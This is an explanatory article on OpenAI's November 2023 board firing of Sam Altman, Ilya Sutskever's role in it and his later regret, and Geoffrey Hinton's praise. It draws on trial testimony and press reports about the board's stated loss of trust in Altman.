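# Geoffrey Hinton's Praise for the Firing of Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever's Regret

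## Hinton, Sutskever and the OpenAI board before November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, was one of the four directors who removed him. On 20 November, while most of the staff were threatening to quit, Sutskever posted a short statement on X. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023), in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*, quoted its opening: "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions."

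Nearly eleven months later, on 8 October 2024, Geoffrey Hinton, who had supervised Sutskever's doctorate, won a share of the Nobel Prize in Physics. At a press conference that day he thanked his mentors and students, then said he was "particularly proud of the fact that one of my students fired Sam Altman". The remark appears in ABC News' *AI is having its Nobel moment*.

Hinton took pride in his former student Sutskever's part in firing Altman, which Sutskever had publicly said he regretted. When reporters asked Hinton to explain, he cited AI safety, the work and policy intended to keep AI systems, especially very capable ones, from causing serious harm or escaping human control. If Sutskever voted for that reason, his regret looks like a retreat from it. Hinton may instead have praised him for a motive he didn't have. Sutskever may also have regretted how the decision turned out while still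 thinking the grounds for it were good. Which reading is right depends partly on what Sutskever believed before the vote and partly on how much one vote could do on that board.

### Toronto, Google and OpenAI

Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist and an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto. He spent most of his career on neural networks, programs in which many simple units, loosely modelled on neurons, learn by changing the strength of the connections between them. For much of that time, most of his field thought the idea was hopeless. In 1986 he, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published a paper in *Nature* that made one training method, backpropagation, widely known. The method measures how wrong a network's answer is, then works backwards through the layers to find how much each connection contributed to the error. Each connection gets a small correction, and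 the process repeats over many examples. Most modern AI systems learn this way, according to UC San Diego's *Nobel Prize Winner, ‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton*. The Nobel committee instead singled out the Boltzmann machine, a type of network that Hinton developed with Terrence Sejnowski.

Sutskever came from Soviet Russia, grew up in Jerusalem from the age of five and later studied under Hinton in Toronto (Mollman, *Who is Ilya Sutskever*, 2023), where he took his doctorate in 2013 (Business Today, 2023). The year before, he, Hinton and a fellow graduate student, Alex Krizhevsky, had built AlexNet, a neural network trained to identify objects in photographs. It recognised patterns far better than most researchers had thought such networks could, and many people in the field date the current era of AI from it. AlexNet was the obvious example when Hinton spoke, after the Nobel announcement,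 of students "much cleverer than me, who actually made things work" (University of Toronto, *In his words*).

Google then bought DNNresearch, the small company that had grown out of Hinton's group, and both Sutskever and Hinton joined Google. Sutskever helped show there that the kind of pattern recognition AlexNet performed on images could also work on words and sentences, a line of research that led to chatbots.

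Sutskever left Google in 2015 to become a co-founder and the chief scientist of OpenAI. Elon Musk, who was helping to start OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, had pressed him to join, while Demis Hassabis of Google's DeepMind had urged him to stay. Musk recalled that Sutskever "went back and forth" before agreeing (Mollman, 2023, *What Elon Musk has said about Ilya Sutskever*). At OpenAI, Sutskever played a large part in developing the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, forerunners of ChatGPT.

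Hinton was accurate in calling Sutskever "one of my students," and the two had done some of their best-known work together. But Hinton had stopped supervising Sutskever a decade before the board's vote to fire Altman, and they worked for competing companies for most of that decade. Anything Hinton knew about OpenAI's board therefore did not come from working with Sutskever.

### A charity in charge of a company

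OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, benefits all of humanity. Donations did not cover the cost of the computers and researchers this seemed to need, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a company, controlled by the non-profit's board, that could take outside investment.

Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wrote the post in which OpenAI (2019) explained the arrangement. Investors and employees could earn a return, but only up to a cap, which for the first round of investors was 100 times what they had put in. Anything above the cap belonged to the charity. Investors and staff signed agreements accepting that the company's duty to OpenAI's charter, its founding statement of principles, came first, even if they lost some or all of their money. Only a minority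 of directors could hold a financial stake in the company at any one time, and those who did could not vote on matters where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

By 2023 Microsoft had put more than $10bn into OpenAI, but neither it nor any other investor had a seat on the board, as The Economist explained that November in *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. So on paper, no shareholder could block or reverse a dismissal. The directors also decided when OpenAI had reached AGI, after which Microsoft's licence would no longer cover new technology.

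In practice, the charity had less control than its paperwork suggested. OpenAI trained and ran its models entirely in Microsoft's data centres, and Mathews (2023), in *How OpenAI’s unusual governance structure backfired*, quoted a colleague who thought this dependence amounted to giving Microsoft unwritten control. The board also had no legal power to make employees stay.

The 2019 rules allowed a minority of directors to have a financial interest in OpenAI, so Mathews's statement that none could seems to be wrong. When OpenAI (2023) announced Altman's departure, it said only that the independent directors held no equity. Sutskever has since testified that he owned a stake when he left the company in 2024, and when asked about his equity at the time of the firing, he did not dispute that he had some. So he had money at risk when he voted, unlike the three independent directors.

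According to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, the company's for-profit arm has since become a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose alongside profit, and the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it.

### Six directors and four votes

In early November 2023 the non-profit board had six members. Three were co-founders who worked at OpenAI:

- Sam Altman, the chief executive
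- Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chairman
- Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist

The other three came from outside:

- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora
- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur
- Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology

The Economist reported that OpenAI's bylaws, which date from January 2016, let a majority of directors add or remove board members. The board had six members, so removing Altman took four votes. Nobody could expect Altman to vote for his own removal, and Brockman was close enough to him to resign in protest the day it happened. All four of the other directors therefore had to vote for removal, since the three independent directors alone could manage only a three-three split.

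All four votes, including Sutskever's, were therefore needed to remove Altman. Saying that Sutskever "fired Sam Altman" leaves out the other three directors, but it is fairer than it might sound. He was the only one of the four who worked at the company, and he had sent the independent directors a long memo arguing that Altman should go.

The numbers had been less favourable not long before. Newsday reported that three other directors had left earlier in 2023: Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn; Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's company Neuralink; and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman. On a board of nine, a majority is five, and the same four people would have needed one more vote. (The Economist has the board shrinking to six a year earlier, in 2022, but Newsday gives the names of the people who left, which makes its dating the easier one to trust.)

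These departures mattered to Sutskever. Questioned by a lawyer under oath in 2025, he agreed that he had been waiting for the balance of the board to allow Altman's replacement. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* gives his condition as "that the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam". He could not recall exactly who had left or why. Still, his answer makes it hard to see his vote as an impulse that November, or as something the independent directors talked him into.

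### Where the three men stood on AI risk

Hinton left Google in May 2023. According to a later ABC News summary, he wanted to talk more freely about the dangers of AI, particularly the possibility that people lose control of machines that become more intelligent than they are. He also worried about misuse, and told the *New York Times* that it was hard to see how to "prevent the bad actors from using it for bad things". He has mostly refrained from attacking Google itself.

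Sutskever stayed at OpenAI but changed what he worked on. In July 2023 he and his colleague Jan Leike announced OpenAI's Superalignment team, which they would lead together. The team would study how people might keep superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to the goals they intend for it. Sutskever thought superintelligence could arrive within ten years. In the announcement, which Mollman quotes, he and Leike warned that it "could lead to the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction".

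Sutskever had already expressed concern in 2019, when a post he wrote with Brockman listed machines pursuing badly specified goals among the dangers of AGI, along with malicious users and an economy growing out of control. The post also committed OpenAI to merging with another organisation that shared its values if that would avoid a race in which safety came second, even if investors then received no payouts. Company posts are partly advertising, and OpenAI had reasons to sound responsible while it was raising money. But Sutskever moved his own working time to AI safety four years later, which is better evidence of his concern than the post alone.

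Hinton, Sutskever and Altman all signed the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023. The signatories declared in a single sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Impersonation is unlikely, since the organisation confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

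Altman also signed the statement, so it is nearly useless for distinguishing the three men's views. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, signed it too, as did two more of the company's co-founders, John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba. In public, at least, Sutskever and Altman agreed that advanced AI might be catastrophic. Their division by the autumn could have been over how fast to release products, how much to spend on precautions, or whether Altman told his colleagues the truth, and only some of these are disagreements about safety. Signing did not commit anyone to slow down or give anything up, so Hinton's resignation and Sutskever's change of research are better evidence of their convictions than their signatures.

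### The lawsuit as a source

Most of the sworn evidence about the vote comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a federal case in Oakland, California. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying the non-profit mission he had supported with $38 million. His main claims were unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, meaning the misuse of assets given for a charitable purpose. The reasons for Altman's dismissal were a side issue, but the magistrate judge ruled that the lawyers could ask about them.

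Sutskever gave a deposition (sworn pretrial testimony) in San Francisco on 1 October 2025. The trial began in April 2026, and Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) lists him among the witnesses. He testified on 11 May and confirmed that he had written the memo about Altman (Fortune, 2026).

A week later, on 18 May, the nine jurors found unanimously for OpenAI after about two hours of deliberation. The statute of limitations gave Musk three years to sue, and the jury found that he had known of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict the same day and dismissed the case, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk promised to appeal.

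Gulf News' *Case adds to recent legal setbacks and settlements for mega-billionaire* states that the jurors never reached the merits because the suit came too late. The verdict for OpenAI therefore does not settle whether Altman was honest with his board. The testimony is still useful, but it needs some care. Sutskever was recalling events almost two years old and often answered that he did not remember. His financial interest in OpenAI had grown in value since he left, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. He had also co-founded a new AI company, Safe Superintelligence, in 2024. His interest in OpenAI's value gave him a reason to go easy on its chief executive, so what he said against Altman is somewhat easier to believe than his criticism of how the board removed Altman.

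## Why Sutskever voted to remove Altman

In the 2025 deposition, Sutskever said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year before he voted for it. When OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked how long he had been planning to propose it, he replied that "planning" was the wrong word, because removal had not been feasible while most of the board was friendly with Altman.

That dates his doubts to November 2022 or earlier. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so Sutskever was already considering Altman's removal at about the time of the release, and perhaps well before. He announced the Superalignment team about eight months later. Events in autumn 2023, such as a product launch or a quarrel over a promotion, can help explain when the firing happened, but not why Sutskever first wanted to replace Altman.

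### From a conversation to a memo

Toner testified that the removal began when Sutskever contacted her and said he had serious concerns about Altman, according to Robertson and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. Sutskever recalled talking to her "not too frequently" in 2023 before that conversation, and to McCauley no more often.

He then discussed Altman with all three independent directors, who shared his concern. Sutskever thought D'Angelo had most likely asked him for evidence, though it might have been all three together. As best he could recall, the request was a question about whether he had screenshots. He wrote the 52-page memo in response. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked whether he had wanted the directors to act on it. Sutskever said he had wanted them to know about the matter but that, in his opinion, action was appropriate, and he specified "termination" when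 Molo asked what action he meant.

He sent the memo only to the independent directors, in a disappearing email, because he worried that it might leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He also wrote a similar memo criticising Brockman and sent it to the board.

The secrecy makes sense if Sutskever was right about Altman, because a chief executive who wins people over and plays them off against each other could do the same to the directors if warned. But it also meant that Altman could not answer the allegations before the directors acted on them, and that nobody else named in the memo could point out a mistake.

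Some coverage of the trial makes the preparation sound much longer. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof of alleged* (2026) reports that Sutskever testified to spending about a year gathering evidence for the board. But the same article reports him confirming that he had been *thinking* about removal for at least a year, and that he prepared the document because the board asked for it. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) also says he thought about his concerns for about a year, and doesn't mention him collecting anything.

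The deposition suggests that Sutskever most likely considered removing Altman for a year or more, then put a case together fairly quickly in autumn 2023. The directors asked for screenshots only after he had talked to them, and most or all of the ones he used came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, so he can hardly have been building up a file of his own. Reuters seems to have merged the two stages in its opening line. The distinction matters because a year spent collecting evidence against a colleague would look like a campaign, and a year's work would probably have produced a better-checked document.

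### What was in it and where it came from

On the first page, Sutskever accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. He confirmed in the deposition that this was his view at the time. He said he had been "pretty careful" and had tried to build a picture from many small pieces of evidence.

Much of what the public knows about those pieces comes from passages that the lawyers read out in the deposition. Eddy, whose client had an interest in making the memo look weak, went through it item by item and asked Sutskever how he knew each thing and whether he had checked it. The answers were not good for the memo:

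| Allegation | Where Sutskever got it | Whom he did not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Altman lied to Murati about what Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive and lawyer, thought about a safety review | Murati's screenshots | Kwon |
| Y Combinator, the start-up incubator Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour | Murati, passing on a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive | Lightcap |
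| Altman retaliated in subtle ways after Murati gave him feedback | Murati, who also supplied her written review of Altman | Diane Yoon, who had been present at meetings between the two |
| Brockman had not left Stripe, his previous employer, by choice | Murati | Brockman |

When asked why he had not spoken to the people named, Sutskever said it had not occurred to him. He had "fully believed" what Murati told him. In the memo, he had suggested that the directors talk to certain colleagues, including the research executive Bob McGrew, but he never discussed with the other directors whether anyone should do so, and he did not know whether anyone had. The Y Combinator story shows the risk of not checking such claims. It had reached the directors through two intermediaries, and Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, has since publicly denied that it fired Altman.

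One section, about Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher who later succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, did not rest entirely on hearsay. Sutskever wrote that Altman had lied, had undermined both him and Murati, and had set Pachocki against him. When Eddy asked what the lie was, Sutskever said Altman had been telling him and Pachocki "conflicting things about the way the company would be run". Sutskever knew first-hand at least what Altman had told him, but he also had a grievance in the dispute he was describing.

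Another section covered events from years earlier, when Dario Amodei, now the head of the rival company Anthropic, still worked at OpenAI. Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and to have Brockman fired. Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. He told Eddy that, overall, he felt they were unfair and Altman should have rejected them outright.

Murati has since repeated the core of the complaint under oath. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, reported that she said in video testimony that Altman had undermined her and pitted other executives against one another. Asked whether she had found him candid and honest by autumn 2023, she replied, "Not always." According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among* (2026),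 she was concerned that he was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person".

Murati's sworn testimony makes it less likely that Sutskever misunderstood her or exaggerated, but it doesn't independently confirm most of the memo's items, because she was their source. She was not an unwitting source. Reuters reported Sutskever's testimony that the two had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", and he thought it likely, though he could not definitely recall, that he had shown her the finished memo.

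Toner and McCauley are better witnesses on this point, because some of what they described had happened to them. Toner learned from screenshots on Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT, Robertson and Lopatto reported. She wasn't surprised: "I was used to the board not being very informed about things." McCauley testified that Altman had lied to another director by saying that McCauley intended to remove Toner from the board, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She could judge that claim from her own knowledge, without Murati's screenshots. She also testified that the board was hearing about a "toxic culture" in which other people copied Altman's dishonesty, as Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reported, but there she was relying on what others had told her.

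Altman rejects all of this. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he told the court in May 2026 (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’ in trial*). Molo said this did not answer his question, which was whether Altman had misled people when doing business. "I do not think so," Altman replied, as Hairsine reported for the German broadcaster DW. When Molo said that business associates had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman said he had heard people say that, according to Bloomberg.

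These general answers don't explain the particular incidents. On the other hand, nearly everyone who testified against Altman had lost a fight with him or was working elsewhere in the industry by 2026. The evidence that he wasn't fully honest with his colleagues comes from several people and is fairly strong. The individual stories in Sutskever's memo are weaker than you would expect from their number. But Sutskever believed them, which is what matters for his motives, and nobody in the case seems to have argued that he didn't.

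### GPT-4 Turbo and the deployment safety board

The item about Kwon comes closest to AI safety of any in the memo. OpenAI's internal deployment safety board (DSB) reviewed new models before release. The model in question was GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced on 6 November 2023, eleven days before the firing.

In testimony the jury watched, Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the DSB. She said she then checked with Kwon. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, as she understood it, she said no.

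If she is right, the chief executive gave his chief technology officer a false reason for skipping a safety review. That would be serious at a company with OpenAI's stated mission, and people who think the firing was about safety understandably point to it. The same article on OpenAI's safety record also lists the deployment of GPT-4 in India among the red flags that led the board to fire Altman.

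Sutskever seems to have cared more about Altman's alleged lie than about whether GPT-4 Turbo had been reviewed. He put the episode under the heading "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", which framed the offence as lying to a colleague. He told Eddy he did not know whether the model had gone through the DSB. He had thought at the time that he knew whether Altman was for or against a review, but "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it." His information all came from Murati, and he had not spoken to Kwon. Someone whose main worry was that an unreviewed model might reach the public would surely have tried to find out whether the review took place.

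Although Altman had allegedly lied to Murati about the safety review, she testified that her criticism of him was "completely management related". She had wanted him to lead clearly and to stop undermining her in a hard job.

### Other signs that safety was the reason

Sutskever has loosely connected Altman's conduct with safety. At the trial, Reuters reported, he testified that it was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI. But this wording is broad. Lying and infighting would hinder any large project, including OpenAI's project of building AGI safely. Ortutay and O'Brien reported that the damage he had in mind when he wrote the memo was a loss of trust and productivity, a complaint a manager might make about a colleague at almost any company.

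On the day of the firing, Sutskever had explained it in grander terms. When some employees called it a coup, he disagreed and said it was "the board doing its duty to the mission of the nonprofit". Although an appeal to the mission was the obvious way to defend an unpopular decision to angry staff, he made it before he had any regret to explain, and it fits what he had been saying about AGI for years.

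The idea of a quarrel over speed came mainly from the press. Within a day or so of the firing, the technology journalist Kara Swisher, citing unnamed sources, wrote that OpenAI's developer conference on 6 November, and the way it introduced the new store for custom chatbots, was the moment when Altman was seen as "pushing too far, too fast". Fortune (2025), drawing on extracts from a book about OpenAI, later described a "safety-minded" Sutskever whose plans for AGI were derailed when ChatGPT set off a rush of investment that he could no longer control and that strengthened Altman's position.

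Sutskever's unease about the commercial rush probably played some part in his view of Altman, but the timing makes it doubtful as the main cause, because he was already considering removal by about the time ChatGPT came out. Swisher's reporting also included a less flattering explanation, that Sutskever's tensions with Altman and Brockman over "role and influence" had been growing and that he had got the board on his side. The Pachocki section of the memo, where Sutskever complains of being undermined himself, partly supports this. The passages the lawyers read out in the deposition contain no argument that OpenAI was releasing models too fast.

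### The denials

In its public explanation on 17 November, the board said that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and was thereby "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities" (Fortune, 2023). It did not mention an unsafe product.

Four people gave this reason, and it is not quite the one Sutskever gave in his memo. He wrote mostly about how Altman treated executives, whereas the announcement was about how Altman treated directors. Toner's testimony covered both. She spoke of a "pattern of behavior" with no single cause. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* reproduces her fuller list: Altman's honesty and candour, his resistance to oversight, his manipulation of board processes, and concerns that two members of his inner management team had raised about how he managed people. Those two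 were presumably Sutskever and Murati. The independent directors had their own complaints about Altman, and Sutskever brought them new ones from inside the company.

Three days after the firing, Emmett Shear denied outright that safety was the cause. Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, had just agreed to become the second interim chief executive in three days. Shear (2023) wrote on X that he had checked the reasoning before he took the job. "The board did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety," he wrote, and "their reasoning was completely different from that". He added that he would not have been crazy enough to accept "without board support for commercializing our awesome models".

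People who suspected a safety dispute pointed to the word "specific". They argued that Shear could have left it out if safety had nothing to do with the firing, so he must have been leaving room for a more general disagreement. That is a fair reading of the first half of his sentence, but the second half leaves much less room for it. In a later interview, Shear went further and said he did not think Altman and the board differed significantly about how soon powerful AI would come or how dangerous it would be. The better reason for caution is that Shear wrote the post after about a day in the job, when he knew only what the directors had chosen to tell him and was trying to keep customers and staff from leaving.

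A much longer inquiry reached the same conclusion. After Altman returned, a committee of two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the affair (OpenAI, 2023). The lawyers conducted dozens of interviews, including with Sutskever, and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024. According to this summary, the board removed Altman because their relationship had broken down and they had lost trust in each other. The lawyers ruled out worries about whether the products were safe and secure, how fast OpenAI was developing them, the state of its finances, and what it had told investors, customers and business partners. The lawyers also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

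OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) noted that OpenAI did not release the report itself. The summary therefore comes from a company selling AI products, which had a strong reason to tell customers that the products' safety had never been in question. It also appeared in the same announcement as Altman's return to the board. One might discount it heavily for these reasons.

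Some of the summary of WilmerHale's review went against OpenAI's interest, however. WilmerHale concluded that the old board's statement of 17 November "accurately recounted" the decision and the reasons for it. A summary written purely to clear Altman would hardly have included that, since it means the directors did fire him because they thought he had not been candid with them. They may still have been wrong about him, and the lawyers also found that the board had acted in a hurry and without a full inquiry. But Shear, Toner and the board's own announcement, all with quite different interests, agree with the summary about what the directors were thinking.

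Sutskever's reaction to an article by Toner is further evidence against the idea that the four directors were a safety faction. The article, published in October 2023, criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. He thought publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He discussed with Altman whether she should be asked to leave the board, and at one point he supported the idea. A few weeks later, he and Toner both voted to fire Altman. Sutskever could have shared her worries about AI and still disliked seeing a director criticise the company in public, but he does not seem to have been judging who was an ally or opponent by their views on AI risk.

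### Was candour a safety matter?

All of these denials distinguish safety from honesty, but some people would say there was no such distinction at OpenAI. Only the non-profit board could hold the company to its mission even when that reduced profit, and its independent directors were not there from day to day. Sutskever recalled seeing McCauley at the office about as often as there were board meetings. Such directors know only what the chief executive tells them and what they happen to learn elsewhere. If he misleads them, they cannot tell whether a model has been through its safety review or whether the company is about to do something reckless. On this view, a dishonest chief executive had disabled the main safeguard, so the directors did not have to wait for a dangerous product before acting.

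McCauley took more or less this position at the trial. She was concerned that Altman was not forthcoming enough with the board for its unusual structure to work. According to Piedmont Exedra, she described growing doubts about whether the board was exercising meaningful oversight of the for-profit company, at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". Toner similarly concluded from how she had learned about ChatGPT that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role".

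The argument has limits. Every board needs an honest chief executive, and directors of all kinds of companies fire people for lying to them without calling it a safety measure. If every lie told by the head of an AI company is a safety issue, then saying that Altman's firing was about safety tells us very little. The argument is convincing in McCauley's case because she tied the lack of candour to what the board was there to prevent, and said that this was becoming more urgent. It is also consistent with the WilmerHale summary. The lawyers ruled out concerns about *product* safety and the pace of development, but a director could have had neither concern and still thought that an uninformed board was dangerous.

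This explanation fits Sutskever less well than it fits the two women. He worked at OpenAI every day and did not depend on Altman's reports to know what was going on. The lies he wrote about were mostly told to executives, including him. In the parts of the memo that have come out, he complains that Altman was a bad and untruthful manager, and only the item on GPT-4 Turbo involves a safeguard.

Sutskever told the directors that Altman lied to his colleagues and turned them against each other. He would have had much the same case if OpenAI had made something harmless. His belief in the dangers of AGI probably made Altman's faults seem worse to him, and it may be why he wanted Altman fired when another executive might have grumbled or left, but that is an inference from the rest of his career.

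## From the vote to the public regret in three days

Sutskever and the three independent directors voted 4-0 to remove Altman, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). Sutskever told him on a video call on Friday 17 November 2023. 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese magazine article based on Karen Hao's book about OpenAI, reports that Altman was in a Las Vegas hotel, getting ready to watch the Formula One race. In its account, Sutskever told Altman that he had lost his job and that an announcement was about to go out, and Altman asked how he could help. Altman, however, testified that he told the directors, "If this is the decision, this is a terrible way to execute it," and that they replied it was too late to stop it, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge.

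OpenAI's announcement named Murati, who had supplied most of the evidence in Sutskever's memo, as interim chief executive. The directors also removed Brockman from the board but did not dismiss him from the company, though people often say the board fired both him and Altman. Brockman resigned the same day.

The directors had consulted very few people. Toner confirmed under questioning that they had not heard Altman's or Brockman's side, looked at either man's personnel file, or sought advice from Microsoft or any other investor or customer (Field and Lopatto, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). So when the news came out on Friday, nobody with money or influence over the staff was ready to defend the decision.

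In the deposition, Eddy read Sutskever a line from a *Wall Street Journal* article that described him as astounded because he had expected the employees to cheer. He said he had not expected cheering, but had not expected them "to feel strongly either way". He had worked alongside these people for eight years, yet he badly misjudged them, and some were calling the firing a coup before the day was over.

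### The weekend of 18 and 19 November

Sutskever testified that he deliberately avoided the internet that weekend and at first knew nothing of Microsoft's plans or the staff revolt, CTech reported. He can't have remained unaware for long, though, because he was on calls with the other directors and was present when OpenAI's executives confronted the board.

The executives told the directors that OpenAI would not survive unless Altman came back, and that destroying the company would be inconsistent with its mission. In the deposition, Sutskever recalled Toner answering that destroying it would be consistent with the mission, and saying so "even more directly" than he was. He no longer remembered his reaction. When Eddy asked whether he had agreed, he said he could imagine agreeing in extreme circumstances, but that at that point his answer was "definitely" no.

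He did not say when the meeting took place, but it was probably before Monday morning, because by then the staff were accusing the board in writing of being willing to destroy the company.

The outrageous-sounding remark follows from OpenAI's own rules, which put the mission ahead of the company and its investors. A director who thought the company had become a danger to the mission would have been entitled, perhaps obliged, to let it fail. It is much less clear what its failure would have achieved that weekend. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology, ran the data centres and was preparing to hire OpenAI's staff. They could have carried on with much the same work at an ordinary company, with no charity in control.

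That week, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, publicly told the journalist Kara Swisher that Microsoft was below, above and around OpenAI. He explained at the trial that he had meant computing power, products such as Copilot, and the interface through which other software uses the models. He had wanted to reassure people who were asking whether everything would collapse if OpenAI disappeared.

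Someone very worried about AI could therefore have disagreed with Toner on safety grounds alone. It's unclear whether Sutskever reasoned this way. He gave no argument for his "definitely", and if he didn't yet know about Microsoft's plans, he can't have had this argument in mind.

#### The Anthropic proposal

That same weekend, most likely on Saturday, the directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, a competitor founded by seven former OpenAI leaders and known for its emphasis on safety. Sutskever testified that under the proposal, Anthropic would also have taken over OpenAI's leadership.

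Sutskever first heard of the proposal from Toner on a board call. He did not know whether she or Anthropic had approached the other. A second call followed with Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei and at least one other person from Anthropic. The Anthropic participants were excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles, which Sutskever could not specify, and the talks ended almost immediately. He had been "very unhappy" about the proposal. The other directors were "a lot more supportive", he said, and he recalled Toner as the most supportive.

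Toner confirmed the main facts in testimony reported by Field and Lopatto, saying that the board discussed a merger and the possibility of Dario Amodei becoming OpenAI's chief executive. She called it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", which is less enthusiastic than Sutskever remembered but hardly contradicts him. Anthropic does not seem to have given its own account, so it remains unclear who made the first call.

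Eddy, OpenAI's lawyer, tried to suggest an answer by asking Sutskever about Toner's past ties to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Sutskever connected Holden Karnofsky with the organisation and confirmed that Karnofsky was married to Daniela Amodei. These connections might explain how the two sides got on the phone so quickly, but they aren't evidence of who called whom. Eddy also had an obvious interest in making Toner, a director who had voted against Altman, look partial to a competitor.

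Sutskever opposed the proposed merger with Anthropic, and when Eddy asked why, he answered, "I just didn't want to." If he had removed Altman mainly to make the development of AGI more cautious, the merger ought to have had some appeal, especially since the 2019 post he wrote with Brockman had promised a merger if that would avert an unsafe race.

This shouldn't be given too much weight. The 2019 promise was about avoiding a race, whereas this merger was a rescue that a few people had improvised over a weekend, and Sutskever had a poor opinion of the terms Dario Amodei had tried to set when he worked at OpenAI. A person can care a great deal about safety and doubt that this merger would help. Still, his answer is that of someone attached to OpenAI itself, which makes his other statements from those days easier to understand.

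#### The first attempt to bring Altman back

Murati, meanwhile, was using her position as interim chief executive to try to get Altman reinstated. While he was out of the job, he texted her to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction. "Sam this is very bad," she replied. Ortutay and O'Brien say the exchange became a popular joke online during the trial.

The directors resisted Murati and replaced her with Emmett Shear. At a Bloomberg conference in June 2026, Murati said that she had acted once she realised the firing might be catastrophic for the company, and that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart otherwise. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview, also cites Toner's less flattering view, from her testimony, that Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind was blowing without realising that she was the one who decided it.

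### Microsoft's offer and the staff letter

By Monday 20 November, the attempt to bring Altman back had failed, Shear was in charge, and Altman and Brockman had agreed to go to Microsoft, according to that morning's round-up in Fortune (2023).

Nadella hired them because he wanted Microsoft to "hang onto the band that created all this technology". He testified that he had first heard of people leaving OpenAI and then of plans for a new company, which he found "very concerning". *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reported that he denied having demanded Altman's reinstatement and said he had been trying to steady OpenAI while preparing to take in its people if he had to. One of Musk's lawyers, Marc Toberoff, said Nadella had been instrumental both in Altman's return and in choosing the new board. Toberoff's claim has some support, since Nadella acknowledged that he and his colleagues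 had discussed 14 possible directors and objected to at least two, although he described Microsoft's input as suggestions.

Microsoft then extended its offer to everyone at OpenAI. That made a mass resignation much more believable, because employees could now follow Altman without losing their income.

The staff made the threat in an open letter to the board the same day. They said Microsoft had assured them that a new subsidiary had jobs for all OpenAI employees, and that they would move there "imminently" unless every current director resigned. They also wanted Altman and Brockman back. They accused the directors of negotiating in bad faith and never providing evidence for their allegations against Altman, and told them, "you do not have the competence to oversee OpenAI".

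Murati was the first to sign the letter, according to 中国企业家杂志. When Hetzner and Ivanova reported on it on Monday morning, it had more than 500 signatures from a staff they put at 700. Eventually, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed.

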